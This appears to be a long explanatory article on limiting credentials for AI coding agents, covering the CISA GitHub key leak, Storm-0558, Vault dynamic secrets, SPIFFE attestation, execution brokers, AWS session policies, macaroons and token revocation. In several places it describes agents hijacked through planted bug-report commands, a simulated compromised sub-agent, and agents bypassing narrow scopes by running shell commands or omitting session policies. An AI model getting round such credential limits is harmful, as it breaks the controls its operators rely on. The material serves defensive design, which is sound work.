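In May 2026, the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organisations on preventing breaches, had kept a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA" since 13 November 2025. It contained administrator keys for three accounts in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, and plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems. The contractor had turned off GitHub's protection against publishing secrets, apparently to move files between a work computer and a home one.

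Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security told KrebsOnSecurity that the most sensitive secrets were published only in late April 2026, so they were public for about three weeks. GitGuardian, which found the leak, had sent the contractor nine automatic warnings by 13 May, according to its account, *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours*. The company reached CISA directly on 15 May, and the repository went offline within hours.

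The AWS keys worked for another 48 hours after the repository went offline, and a private key for a GitHub App still worked on 20 May. Ayrey explains in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* that the private key gave access to every repository in the agency's `cisa-it` organisation, including permission to change their settings and add machines that run their builds. The key had been revoked by 21 May.

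Ayrey counts more than ten procedures for replacing the leaked credentials, across at least six suppliers. Some of the credentials had expiry dates that offered little protection. Six tokens for the agency's store of software packages were due to expire between November 2026 and April 2027, six to eleven months after the leak became known. In its review, which HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* reproduces, CISA admits that replacing keys took longer than expected because its systems are complex and connect to those of its partners.

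The only reported harm was the disruption of responding to the leak. CISA took its development environment offline and replaced every credential in the environments that the contractor administered. In its review, which HSToday reproduces, CISA reports that the leak revealed no data about its customers or missions, and that nobody used the credentials outside its own systems. CISA presumably means that it found no malicious use, since two outside researchers tested some of the credentials. Ayrey logged in to GitHub with the app's key, and Philippe Caturegli tested the AWS keys.

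If the AWS keys had expired after an hour, they would have been invalid for weeks by the time GitGuardian raised the alarm, and CISA would not have needed two days to revoke them. A thief watching GitHub's public feed might still have used them before they expired, since attackers often try honeypot keys posted there within minutes. Narrower permissions would have limited what such a thief could do. Sender-constrained credentials would have been a doubtful safeguard here, because the contractor also uploaded private keys.

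The GitHub App key differs because it is used to obtain other credentials. Anyone who has it can keep requesting new one-hour tokens until the owner revokes the key. The credential broker in the `billing` example holds this kind of key. Using short-lived tokens moves the long-lived secret somewhere easier to guard, but a careless backup can still expose it.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

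An attacker who steals a signing key can forge tokens instead of requesting them. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. Microsoft used the key to sign tokens for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how its email service checked tokens let the forgeries open business and government mailboxes too. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims.

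The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in 2021. By then, however, the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. How and when the group got the key remains unknown, so it is also unclear how long the group had it before using it.

A one-hour token lifetime does not stop someone who can sign a new token every hour. Sender-constraining would not have stopped the group either, since a forger can make the token require their own private key. A properly enforced scope would have confined the forgeries to consumer accounts and kept the intruders out of the government mailboxes. Retiring the key on schedule would have prevented the whole attack, because Microsoft's servers would have rejected anything signed with it.

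### Thefts that leave no report

These cases are among the best documented, but they usually became public because something serious had happened or an outsider had found the leak. They can therefore show how a long-lived or broad credential contributes to a breach, but not how often. The accounts also come largely from companies that decide for themselves what to disclose.

These breaches can't be compared with thefts that failed, because nobody publishes a count of the failures. If someone tries to use a stolen token that has expired, the server rejects it and logs an error. Ordinary programs send expired tokens all the time, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

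Attackers' failed attempts to use credentials occasionally become public. On 9 August 2025, three days before logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker in the Drift breach tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, and Cloudflare rejected it as invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from and didn't explain in its report why the token no longer worked. Okta found the failed attempts on its own account only because news of the Drift breach prompted it to search its logs.

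The counterfactuals also assume that thieves would have kept to the same schedule. Cloudflare's intruder in 2023 waited 27 days, but nothing forced them to hurry. If stolen credentials usually expired within an hour, more thieves would automate their work, as the Drift thief did. Some may be getting faster anyway. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had significantly accelerated the attackers there, though he cited only their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems as evidence. Short lifetimes would therefore probably help no more against the next thief than they would have against Cloudflare's intruder, while a narrow scope would help however fast the thief acted.

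## How does a broker create a credential on demand and take it back?

Cloudflare failed to replace four stolen credentials in 2023 because staff thought nobody used them. A credential broker makes this mistake less likely because it records every credential it creates, gives each one an expiry time and removes it at that time. Vault, a broker from the software company HashiCorp, can create accounts in databases, cloud services and other systems. HashiCorp calls the resulting credentials dynamic secrets.

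### One database password, from request to deletion

Suppose the coding agent's next bug is wrong invoice totals, so the agent has to read invoices in a PostgreSQL database. In HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management*, an administrator prepares for such requests by giving Vault its own powerful database account and then defining a role. The role is a template containing the SQL commands that create a user and the limits on how long that user may exist. The example role, `pg-ro`, issues credentials that last one hour by default and 24 hours at most.

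When the task starts, the following happens:

1. The program that hosts the agent proves its identity to Vault, which returns a login token tied to a set of policies.
2. The program uses the token to request a credential from the path `database-app1/creds/pg-ro`. Vault checks that the policies allow this.
3. Vault logs in to PostgreSQL with its own account and runs the role's SQL. The commands create a user with a new name and a random password, set an expiry time on the password and let the user read tables.
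4. Vault records a lease, which holds the credential's issue time, its expiry time and whether the program may renew it.
5. Vault returns the username, the password and an ID for the lease. The program connects to the database directly.
6. At expiry, Vault logs in to PostgreSQL again and deletes the user.

If an agent requests a separate credential for each task, an operator can tell from the database's logs which task ran which query, and can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

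However, the credential is only as narrow as its template. HashiCorp's example lets the user read every table in the database's public schema, which might include customers' addresses as well as invoices. To confine the agent to invoices, an administrator has to write another role that names that table.

Creating and deleting users can also lock tables and slow a busy database. With HashiCorp's alternative, a static role, Vault keeps one permanent user and changes its password on a schedule, every 24 hours in the example. All the programs that use the role share that user, so an operator can't tell them apart or cut off just one.

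### Renewal and early cancellation

A program that needs more time can renew its lease. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that the requested time counts from the moment of the request, not from the old expiry. If a lease runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and the program requests an hour at 9:50, the new expiry is 10:50. If it requests five minutes at 9:15, the lease ends at 9:20, so a program can also use renewal to give up time it doesn't need. Vault may grant a different duration from the one requested, so the program has to check the reply for the actual duration. With a 24-hour maximum, no renewal extends the lease past 9:00 the next morning. After that, the program needs a new user and password.

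Operators can also revoke leases early. Each lease ID begins with the path of the original request, so one command can cancel a single lease, every lease from `pg-ro`, or every lease under `database-app1`. This is useful after an intrusion because the operator doesn't have to work out which passwords the intruder copied. HashiCorp recommends a separate path for each database and application, partly to keep such a command from cutting off unrelated programs. Revoking a login token cancels all the leases obtained with it, so the host program can end the agent's database access by revoking its own token when the task is done.

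The revocation command normally returns before Vault has finished revoking the credentials. HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic credential leases* shows a reply saying that the operations are "queued successfully", when Vault still has to contact the database. Someone responding to an intrusion should therefore check that the database users are gone. They should also stop the intruder from requesting new credentials, which a stolen login token may still allow after every lease is cancelled.

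### The first secret

If the host program logs in to Vault with a password from a settings file, that password is a long-lived credential that can fetch all the short-lived ones. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) calls such a credential "secret zero".

Surapani and colleagues call the same difficulty the bootstrap paradox, because an agent needs a credential to get a credential. They propose separating a starting identity, which shows only what program is running, from the authority to act, which the broker issues after considering the user, the policy and the requested call. A stolen starting identity is then less useful, because the thief still has to make a request that the policy allows. Vault's newer support for AI agents takes a similar approach. According to HashiCorp, it permits an action only if four separate sets of policies all allow it.

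The program still needs to get its starting identity without a stored secret. The usual solution is attestation, in which the platform that runs the program provides evidence of its identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how this works in SPIRE, software that issues SPIFFE identities using a central server and a helper program on each machine. On Amazon's cloud, the helper gets a document identifying the machine from AWS and sends it to the server. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the helper a certificate.

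The agent's host program can then request an identity from the helper over a local connection, without presenting a password. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up properties such as the caller's user account, file path or service account in Kubernetes, a system for running packaged software across many machines. If these match the properties that administrators have registered for a program, the helper returns a short-lived certificate or signed token in that program's name.

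Vault has accepted these identities as logins since version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. In this arrangement, Vault cannot issue the starting identity itself. HashiCorp's *SPIFFE auth method* explains that an outside issuer such as SPIRE must first attest the program. In one HashiCorp demonstration, a program presents a SPIRE token to Vault, receives temporary PostgreSQL credentials and uses them to read fraud alerts. HashiCorp also warns that SPIRE takes real work to run, and says that many organisations can start with the identities that Kubernetes or their cloud provider already issues.

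Attestation still depends on trusting something, which on AWS is Amazon's own system for identifying machines. The SPIFFE project objects to relying on a cloud provider and prefers a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key which cannot leave it, so an attacker who copies the machine's disk and memory still can't impersonate it from other hardware. The chip shows which machine is connecting but not whether someone has tampered with its software. The helper also has to recognise the real SPIRE server, usually by using a file that someone copied to the machine beforehand.

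Coding agents add a complication because they start other processes. If SPIRE recognises the host program only by its user account, any command the agent runs under that account can request the same identity, including one that an attacker planted in a bug report. Running the agent's commands under another account or in a separate container prevents this, as long as the properties registered in SPIRE distinguish those commands from the host program.

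A developer's laptop is harder to verify because no cloud provider can vouch for it. SPIRE offers single-use secrets called join tokens for such machines. Surapani and colleagues list attestation outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem.

### Brokers that make the call themselves

Vault does not handle the queries an agent makes after receiving the password, so it cannot check what a hijacked agent does with its access. Another kind of broker keeps the credential and sends the agent's requests itself.

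*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker of this kind for changes to cloud infrastructure. The agent holds no credential that can change anything. It submits each proposed change to a separate approval service, which checks the proposal and signs a contract for that one action. The contract names the operation, target and parameters, and includes an expiry time and a single-use number.

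The broker checks the signature and compares the request with the contract. It confirms that the contract is still valid and unused, and that the target hasn't changed too much since the approval. It then obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and records the result.

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes to open port 443 in a firewall to one range of internal addresses. AWS can restrict the temporary credential to adding rules to that firewall, for instance with a session policy, but it may not be able to restrict the port number. The broker therefore checks the port and the addresses itself before forwarding the request. If someone has dismantled that part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses the request.

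In 5,000 trials per configuration, He and Yu's prototype added a median delay of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. More than half of the AWS delay came from checking the firewall's current state. The measurements leave out the approval service, so the full delay per action would be longer. The paper also gives two different figures for the time AWS takes to issue a credential, 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds, which makes its breakdown of the delay less trustworthy. The prototype handled at most 240 AWS requests a second, because Amazon began refusing to issue credentials beyond that rate.

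To cancel contracts, an operator advances a shared counter, which invalidates every contract signed before that moment. The prototype's brokers read the counter every five seconds, and all of them were rejecting the old contracts within 5.2 seconds.

In security tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of fault, including altered parameters, reused contracts and an unreachable revocation service. He and Yu also simulated 50 crashes, none of which led to a duplicate change. These tests of the software are useful, but each fault corresponds to a check that He and Yu had built in, so the results provide little evidence about attacks they didn't think of. None of the tests involved an agent trying to get a harmful proposal approved. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker would carry out such a proposal once the approval service had signed it.

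The guarantee also requires AWS or Kubernetes to reject changes from anyone except the broker. An administrator key forgotten in the agent's settings file would let the agent bypass the broker.

He and Yu recommend their design for risky, infrequent changes and leave agents with direct read access. An agent looking for the invoice bug, for example, might run 200 queries. Approving each one separately would be slow, and the approvals would probably be careless, so a temporary password for one table is more practical. A signed contract is better suited to deleting the invoices table.

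### When the database user outlives its lease

Vault can delete a database user only if it can reach the database. HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases* shows what happens when a PostgreSQL server is shut down before a lease expires. Vault tries to delete the user six times, then marks the lease as irrevocable and stops. Versions before 1.8 kept trying indefinitely. In 2020, an operator reported in *Cannot delete old secrets engine* that repeated attempts to reach databases that no longer existed had briefly overloaded Vault's storage.

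Vault keeps a record of an irrevocable lease, which operators can clear with a forced revocation. HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager* explains that this removes the record even if the deletion in the other system fails. In the forum thread *Dynamic database leases not expiring*, an operator reports finding about 12 users still in an Amazon Redshift database past the end of their leases. Forced revocation removed the leases from Vault but left the users in the database. The operator doesn't say whether the passwords still worked.

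A failed revocation is more serious if the credential has no expiry time of its own. HashiCorp's PostgreSQL template sets an expiry time on the password, so the database refuses new logins after that time even if the user still exists, although open connections can continue. Permanent AWS access keys don't expire. If Vault creates one and fails to delete it, it leaves the kind of forgotten long-lived key that a broker should prevent, and after a forced revocation Vault no longer lists it.

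### Too many leases

On average, the number of live leases equals the rate at which Vault issues them multiplied by how long they last. The company in the earlier example, which starts 10 agent tasks an hour, would have about 10 live leases if each task got one database credential for an hour. Vault's default lease time is 768 hours (32 days), according to HashiCorp's *Recommended patterns*, so the company would have about 7,680 live leases if its administrator never changed the default.

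Agents can raise the issue rate a great deal. If the host program requests a new credential for each of the 200 queries in a task instead of reusing the first, Vault issues 2,000 an hour:

| Credentials per task | One-hour lifetime | 32-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 live leases | 7,680 live leases |
| 200 | 2,000 live leases | 1,536,000 live leases |

Ordinary login tokens have leases too, so each login adds a lease. HashiCorp's *Vault limits and maximums* gives an advisory limit of 256,000 leases. At 2,000 new leases an hour with the default lifetime, the company would pass that limit in a little over five days.

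HashiCorp calls runaway growth in the number of leases a lease explosion. Vault keeps leases in memory and loads them all when it starts, so having too many slows a restart and can exhaust the server's memory. Gamble (2017), in *Large number of leaseids*, reported a Vault server that took 30 minutes to start. Irrevocable leases also slow the takeover when a standby server replaces a failed one. HashiCorp's *Prevent lease explosions* warns that the memory drain can spread from one server to the rest and stop the whole cluster from responding.

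Since version 1.16, new installations of Vault's paid edition have been limited to 300,000 leases by default. HashiCorp's *Enforce lease count quotas* calls this number intentionally low, though it is higher than the advisory limit. The quota protects the server's memory, but once Vault reaches it, other programs can't log in. One agent stuck in a request loop could therefore lock out all the others, unless the administrator has set a smaller quota for its role.

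Shorter lifetimes are the simplest remedy, and they help both security and reliability. HashiCorp's advice isn't entirely consistent. *Dynamic secrets management* suggests starting with 24 to 48 hours and adjusting from there, while *Prevent lease explosions* recommends the shortest default possible. A new limit applies only to leases that Vault issues afterwards, so during an explosion operators have to either revoke the old leases or wait for them to expire. Each old lease for a database credential also requires a deletion in the database.

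### The broker's own account

Vault needs a network connection to every database it manages and an account that can create and delete users. An intruder who controls Vault can therefore reach all of those databases. HashiCorp recommends giving each of Vault's accounts only the permissions it needs to create narrower accounts, and using a separate account for each database configuration so that they don't all share one password.

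HashiCorp also recommends that Vault replace the account's password as soon as the administrator enters it. Copies of the original in a settings file or an old email then stop working, and nobody can read the new password out of Vault. This does not protect against someone with permission to edit roles. Vault uses the account to run whatever SQL a role contains, so anyone who can change that SQL can use most of the account's privileges without seeing the password.

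He and Yu's broker concentrates power in the same way, because only the broker can change the production systems, and agents can change nothing while it is down. The SPIFFE project criticises this concentration but concedes that keeping secrets in one well-guarded vault is often better than spreading them across a thousand settings files. That depends on keeping the broker on machines where the agent cannot run commands. A coding agent with a shell on the same server could attack the broker directly, and the one-hour limit on the agent's own password would then offer little protection.

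## How can a broad credential be cut down to one task?

Downscoping exchanges a broad credential for one that allows less. The program requesting the exchange chooses the limit when the task starts, so one broad role can serve many tasks. A Vault role, by contrast, yields a narrow database password only if an administrator has already written a narrow template for it, so a company whose agents do hundreds of different jobs would need hundreds of templates.

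### The intersection rule

Let *P* be the set of everything the parent credential allows, written as pairs of an action and a resource, such as "read `crash-logs/monday.txt`". Let *L* be the set of pairs that the added limit allows. The new credential then allows at most

*P* ∩ *L*,

the pairs that appear in both sets. A careless limit can leave the new credential as broad as its parent, but not broader. If the parent cannot write to a folder, a limit that mentions writing to it adds nothing. A further limit *M* gives *P* ∩ *L* ∩ *M*, so the permissions can only shrink as one agent passes work to another.

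The parent credential has to cover every task that anyone might narrow it to, so someone still holds a broad credential. The broker should hold it rather than the agent.

### One folder in AWS

In AWS, a role is an identity with its own permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. The program sends an AssumeRole request and receives a temporary credential. It can attach a session policy to the request, a document that limits what the credential can do.

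Suppose the `crash-logs` folder is in a bucket named `app-data`, and the company has a role named `bugfix-agent` that can list, read, write and delete everything in that bucket. The broker requests the role for 15 minutes with this session policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::app-data/crash-logs/*"
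  }]
}
```

`s3:GetObject` is AWS's name for reading a file. AWS compares each request with both policies:

| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `crash-logs/monday.txt` | Allows it | Allows it | Allowed |
| Overwrite `crash-logs/monday.txt` | Allows it | Doesn't allow it | Refused |
| Read `customers/addresses.csv` | Allows it | Doesn't allow it | Refused |

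AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* has a milder example, in which the session policy takes away only the right to delete files.

The policy above lets the agent read any file in the folder but not list the files' names, because AWS treats listing as an action on the bucket. The broker has to add a second statement that allows listing, with a condition that restricts it to names beginning with `crash-logs/`. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* warns of the same problem in Google's storage service, where a condition on a file's name works for reading but fails for listing.

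The parent in this exchange is the role rather than the broker's credential, because AWS ignores the broker's own permissions when it sets the new credential's permissions. The session policy is optional, and a program that leaves it out gets everything the role allows. An agent that can assume `bugfix-agent` itself can therefore avoid the session policy's limits by omitting the policy.

An agent also can't easily narrow its AWS credential again for a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work. If it uses the credential to assume another role, it gets that role's permissions instead of a subset of its own. Another AWS operation, GetFederationToken, issues limited credentials, but AWS's *AssumeRole* says that credentials from AssumeRole can't be used to call it. The host program therefore has to ask the broker for a separate credential.

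### When a bucket's own policy names the session

AWS also lets administrators attach a policy to a resource, such as a bucket, to specify who may use it. This can defeat the session policy, depending on how the bucket's policy identifies the agent. Let *I* be what the role's policy allows, *S* what the session policy allows, and *R* what the bucket's policy allows. Within one account, AWS combines them as follows:

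- If the bucket's policy names the role, the session can do (*I* ∪ *R*) ∩ *S*.
- If the bucket's policy names the session, the session can do (*I* ∩ *S*) ∪ *R*.

A session policy doesn't limit permissions that a bucket's policy grants to the session by name, because AWS adds those permissions after applying the session policy. A session's full name consists of the account, the role and a label that the requester chooses. Suppose the policy on a bucket named `customer-exports` lets `assumed-role/bugfix-agent/nightly` read the bucket's files. If the broker labels the coding agent's session `nightly`, the agent can read the customer exports, although its session policy mentions only `crash-logs`. AWS would refuse the request if the bucket's policy named `role/bugfix-agent` instead.

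A broker can avoid this by giving every task a new, unpredictable label, which also makes the task easy to find in the logs. But new labels don't help in a related case that AWS (2025) describes, in which a bucket's policy admits everyone and then uses a condition to restrict access to a particular role. A session policy doesn't limit that permission unless it includes an explicit deny, because a deny in any policy overrides every allow. A broker that needs a firm limit can therefore use the session policy to deny access to all storage outside `app-data` and to every file outside `crash-logs`.

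### Google, Azure, GitHub and OAuth

Google Cloud's equivalent of a session policy is a Credential Access Boundary. It contains up to ten rules, each of which names one storage bucket and the maximum permissions the credential can have there. A rule can also include a condition, such as requiring that a file's name begin with `crash-logs/`. According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, the broker can obtain cryptographic material from Google once and then use it for a set period, such as an hour, to produce many differently narrowed tokens without contacting Google for each one. However, boundaries work only for Google's Cloud Storage. For its other services, Google suggests creating several service accounts with different permissions, which again means preparing a template for every kind of task.

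Microsoft's Azure uses a shared access signature (SAS), a signed string that states what its holder may do, where and until when. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes the type Microsoft recommends. A program logs in with its Azure identity, requests a signing key that lasts up to seven days, and uses the key to sign any number of SAS tokens. Each token allows only what both its text and the program's own permissions allow. For example, a token can let an agent create new files in a directory without overwriting old ones. The agent must not get the signing key, because it could then sign itself a token with all of the program's access to stored files.

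Programs can also sign a SAS with the storage account's permanent key. Such a token has no imposed maximum lifetime, according to Microsoft's *SAS tokens for your storage containers*. An administrator can set an upper limit on the lifetime of SAS tokens for the whole account, but Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* says this limit does not cover the seven-day signing key.

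On GitHub, the broker narrows the coding agent's installation token by listing the allowed repositories and permissions in its request. The list can contain up to 500 repositories, according to GitHub, and the app's installation must already cover all of them. Changing the files that control automated builds requires a separate permission, which the broker can leave out when the agent's task is to fix the bug in `billing`.

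GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens offer similar choices, but a developer has to create each one in a web form. GitHub allows each person 50 tokens and recommends an app for automation. The shortest lifetime is one day, and every token can also read all public repositories. These tokens suit a developer's own script better than an agent that needs a new credential for each task.

OAuth has two general-purpose extensions for narrowing credentials. With token exchange, a program sends an authorization server a token it already has, names the scope and service it wants, and receives a new token. The standard lets the server decide what to issue, so the new token may not be narrower. With resource indicators, a program names the service it wants when it requests a token, and the authorization server marks the token as valid only there. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) point out in *Delegation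 Without Trust* that the Model Context Protocol requires resource indicators, which prevent one tool's server from reusing an agent's token at another. The protocol doesn't require an agent to narrow its permissions when it delegates to another agent.

| Mechanism | Who sets the limit | Finest limit | Lifetime | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS session policy | The program that assumes the role | One action on one resource, where the service supports it | 15 minutes to 12 hours; at most 1 hour if the requester is itself using a role | Most AWS services |
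| Google Credential Access Boundary | A token broker | A role's permissions on files with a given name prefix | Usually about 1 hour | Cloud Storage only |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Whoever holds the signing key | Chosen operations on one file | No stated minimum; at most 7 days | Azure storage |
| GitHub App installation token | The program that holds the app's private key | Chosen permissions on one repository | 1 hour | GitHub |
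| GitHub fine-grained personal token | A person, in a web form | Chosen permissions on one repository | 1 to 366 days, or no expiry | GitHub, with some gaps |
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server, on request | Whatever scopes the service defines | Set by the server | Servers that support it |
| OAuth resource indicators | The authorization server, on request | One service | Set by the server | Servers that support them |

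### Macaroons: limits that any holder can add

In all of these systems, only the issuer or someone with a signing key can narrow a credential for the agent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces an alternative. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add limits, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Nobody who receives the narrowed token can remove those limits.

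Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but recovering the key from the string is infeasible. Suppose a code-hosting service accepts macaroons, and the coding agent uses a sub-agent to read `billing`.

1. The service has a secret key *K*. It chooses an identifier *id* and computes the signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*). It gives *id* and *s*₀ to the host program.
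2. The host program adds the caveat *c*₁, "repository = billing". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one, *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), and gives the agent *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁.
3. Before delegating, the agent adds *c*₂, "action = read", and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). The sub-agent receives *id*, both caveats and *s*₂.
4. The sub-agent sends all of this with its request. The service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

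The sub-agent cannot remove "action = read" because it would need *s*₁, which it never received and cannot calculate from *s*₂. If it changes "billing" to "payroll", the service computes a different final signature and rejects the token. It can add "repository = payroll" as a third caveat, but then no request satisfies all three. A caveat can also set an expiry time, so the agent can shorten the token's lifetime as well as narrow its scope.

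The agent still has its own, broader macaroon after it delegates, so the sub-agent must not be able to read the agent's memory or files. The service also has to be able to enforce each caveat. For example, nobody can limit a macaroon to one folder if the service doesn't support folder restrictions. Every server that checks macaroons also needs *K*, and a thief who steals *K* from any of them can create unlimited tokens. A later design called Biscuit avoids this with public-key signatures, which a server can check without being able to create them. AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub use their own token formats, so a company would mostly use macaroons for its own services or for a broker in front of other services.

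### A test with a compromised sub-agent

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that issues macaroon-style tokens and simulated a sub-agent under an attacker's control. Their artificial environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In the comparison system, the main agent had one broad bearer token and passed it to the sub-agent unchanged. With the broker, the sub-agent received a token that covered only its part of the task and worked only with the sub-agent's identity.

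Across 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, the compromised sub-agent could always perform all 8,100 actions with the shared token, compared with an average of 1.5 with the narrowed token.

Both numbers follow largely from the set-up. The 8,100 is the size of the environment, and the 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks the simulation assigned. Any broker that computed the intersection correctly would have produced the same result. If the sub-tasks had contained 100 actions, the attacker would have reached 100, and an environment ten times as large would have made the improvement look ten times as large. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the ratio of environment size to sub-task size. They put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the environment, but that is also true of any correctly enforced narrow scope.

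They also work for VotalAI, whose product LLM Shield applies the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The experiment does provide some evidence that the code works. The broker rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 deliberate attacks on its design. Each decision took only about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, although a real broker would add network delays.

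Dantuluri and Sundi's review of existing software is more informative. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and read the relevant code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limits what a sub-agent can do unless the developer adds the limits. They also cite an audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

The simulation didn't include a language model, so it cannot show whether a real sub-agent could finish its work with 1.5 actions. It also used an exact list of the actions each sub-task needed, which a developer often doesn't have.

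### Choosing the limit before the task starts

A conventional program makes the same calls each time, so a developer can read the code and list the permissions it needs. AWS says reading the code isn't enough for agents. An agent's code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will use or what it will open with them. For example, the crash report might refer to a settings file in another folder. Under the session policy above, the agent can't read that file, even if the bug is there.

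One way to narrow a credential is to base it on what the agent has used before. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a tool that drafts policies from logs of past use. However, the logs of ten earlier bug fixes may not include the folder that the eleventh needs, and if an earlier run read customer data it didn't need, the draft may allow that too. AWS also lists as a common mistake widening an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error, without checking whether the request was legitimate. A refused request for `customers/addresses.csv` could mean that the policy is too tight, or that an attacker has hijacked the agent.

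One tool's needs are often easier to predict than those of a whole task. A tool that fetches crash reports always reads `crash-logs`, whatever the bug. AWS therefore advises developers who write their own agents to request a new credential, with its own session policy, for each tool call. This works poorly for a command line, which coding agents use constantly, because it can do almost anything. People may also apply the advice loosely. AWS's sample code, for example, attaches a ready-made read-only policy, which prevents changes but lets the agent read everything the role can read.

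### Services that can't express the limit

Even when the developer knows exactly what a task needs, the service may offer only a broader scope. For example, permission to write files in `billing` covers the login code as well as the invoice page. Something other than the credential then has to inspect each request, as He and Yu's broker does with port numbers.

Policy size is another limit. According to AWS, the text of a session policy and the names of any ready-made policies attached to it can total at most 2,048 characters, and customers can't have this limit raised. The policy for `crash-logs` takes about 130 characters without spaces, and each additional folder with a similar-length name adds 37, so about 50 folders would fit. A separate limit on the size of the compressed policies and labels can reduce that number further. An agent that must read 200 scattered folders needs either several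 credentials or a broader pattern that also covers files it doesn't need.

### Agents that run on someone else's software

Some platforms fix the agent's permissions before any task begins. On AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents, each agent runs with an execution role that its developer chooses in advance. AWS says the runtime configuration cannot narrow this role for a single invocation. If two agents run under the same role, one that fixes a spelling mistake has the same permissions as one that repairs the payment system.

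AWS's workaround gives the execution role little more than permission to write logs and assume a second role. For each operation, the agent's code assumes the second role with a session policy that limits its permissions. Because the agent is using one role to obtain another, these credentials last at most an hour. But the agent's own process adds the session policy, so a hijacked agent that can run code there can omit the policy from the request and receive everything the second role allows. A separate broker avoids this, as long as the execution role cannot assume the second role directly.

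Developers using a ready-made coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code can choose which AWS credential it uses but cannot make it attach a session policy to each call. The remaining options are to create a narrow role for the assistant, or to have a script obtain a narrowed credential before the assistant starts. The script narrows the credential for the whole session, not for each step.

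Narrowing one tool's credential also fails if the developer leaves a broader credential where the agent can use it, like the old cloud key in the coding agent's settings file. AWS warns that an assistant can bypass a narrowly limited MCP server by running an ordinary shell command, which calls AWS directly with the developer's own permissions.

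## Is it enough to let a token expire, or must it be revocable?

Even a narrow token can do harm within its scope, so its owner may want to cancel it before it expires. Whether that works depends on how the receiving server checks tokens. If the server only verifies the token's signature locally, the check is fast, but the server will accept a cancelled token until it expires. If it checks the token with the issuer on every request, a cancelled token stops working at once, but each request takes longer and fails when the issuer is down.

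### Two ways to check a token

A self-contained token carries the information the server needs to check it. The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which lists the token's holder, scope and expiry time and ends with the issuer's signature. Suppose the coding agent presents a JWT to its company's log service.

1. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it downloaded earlier.
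2. It compares the expiry time with its own clock.
3. It checks that the token is meant for this service and that the scope covers the request.

If a service checks tokens without contacting the issuer, a token that expires at 11:00 works until then, even if an administrator disables the agent's account at 10:05.

A looked-up token, also called an opaque or reference token, is typically a random string that means nothing without the issuer's records. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to look one up.

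1. The service sends the string to the authorization server, along with a credential of its own. Without that second credential, strangers could submit guesses until they found a valid token.
2. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether this service may accept it.
3. It replies either `"active": true`, usually with the scope and expiry time, or just `"active": false`, with no reason.

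If a lookup takes 10 milliseconds, an agent that makes 200 requests loses only two seconds. The lookups are a bigger burden for a provider with millions of users. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, doesn't offer introspection. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security firm ERNW, reports that Microsoft left it out because an extra round trip for every API call would be too expensive.

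A service can make fewer lookups by reusing each reply for a while. If it keeps replies for one minute, it makes at most one lookup per token per minute, but a revoked token may work for up to a minute longer. Services can also combine the two checks, because introspection works on signed tokens. The log service could rely on the signature when an agent reads a file and look up the token before the agent deletes one.

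### What an OAuth revocation request does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program cancels a token it no longer needs, for instance because the user has logged out. An agent would most obviously do this at the end of a task. If it fixes a bug in ten minutes, cancelling its one-hour token then stops a thief from using it for the remaining 50 minutes.

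1. The host program sends the token to the authorization server, with its own credentials.
2. The server checks those credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this program.
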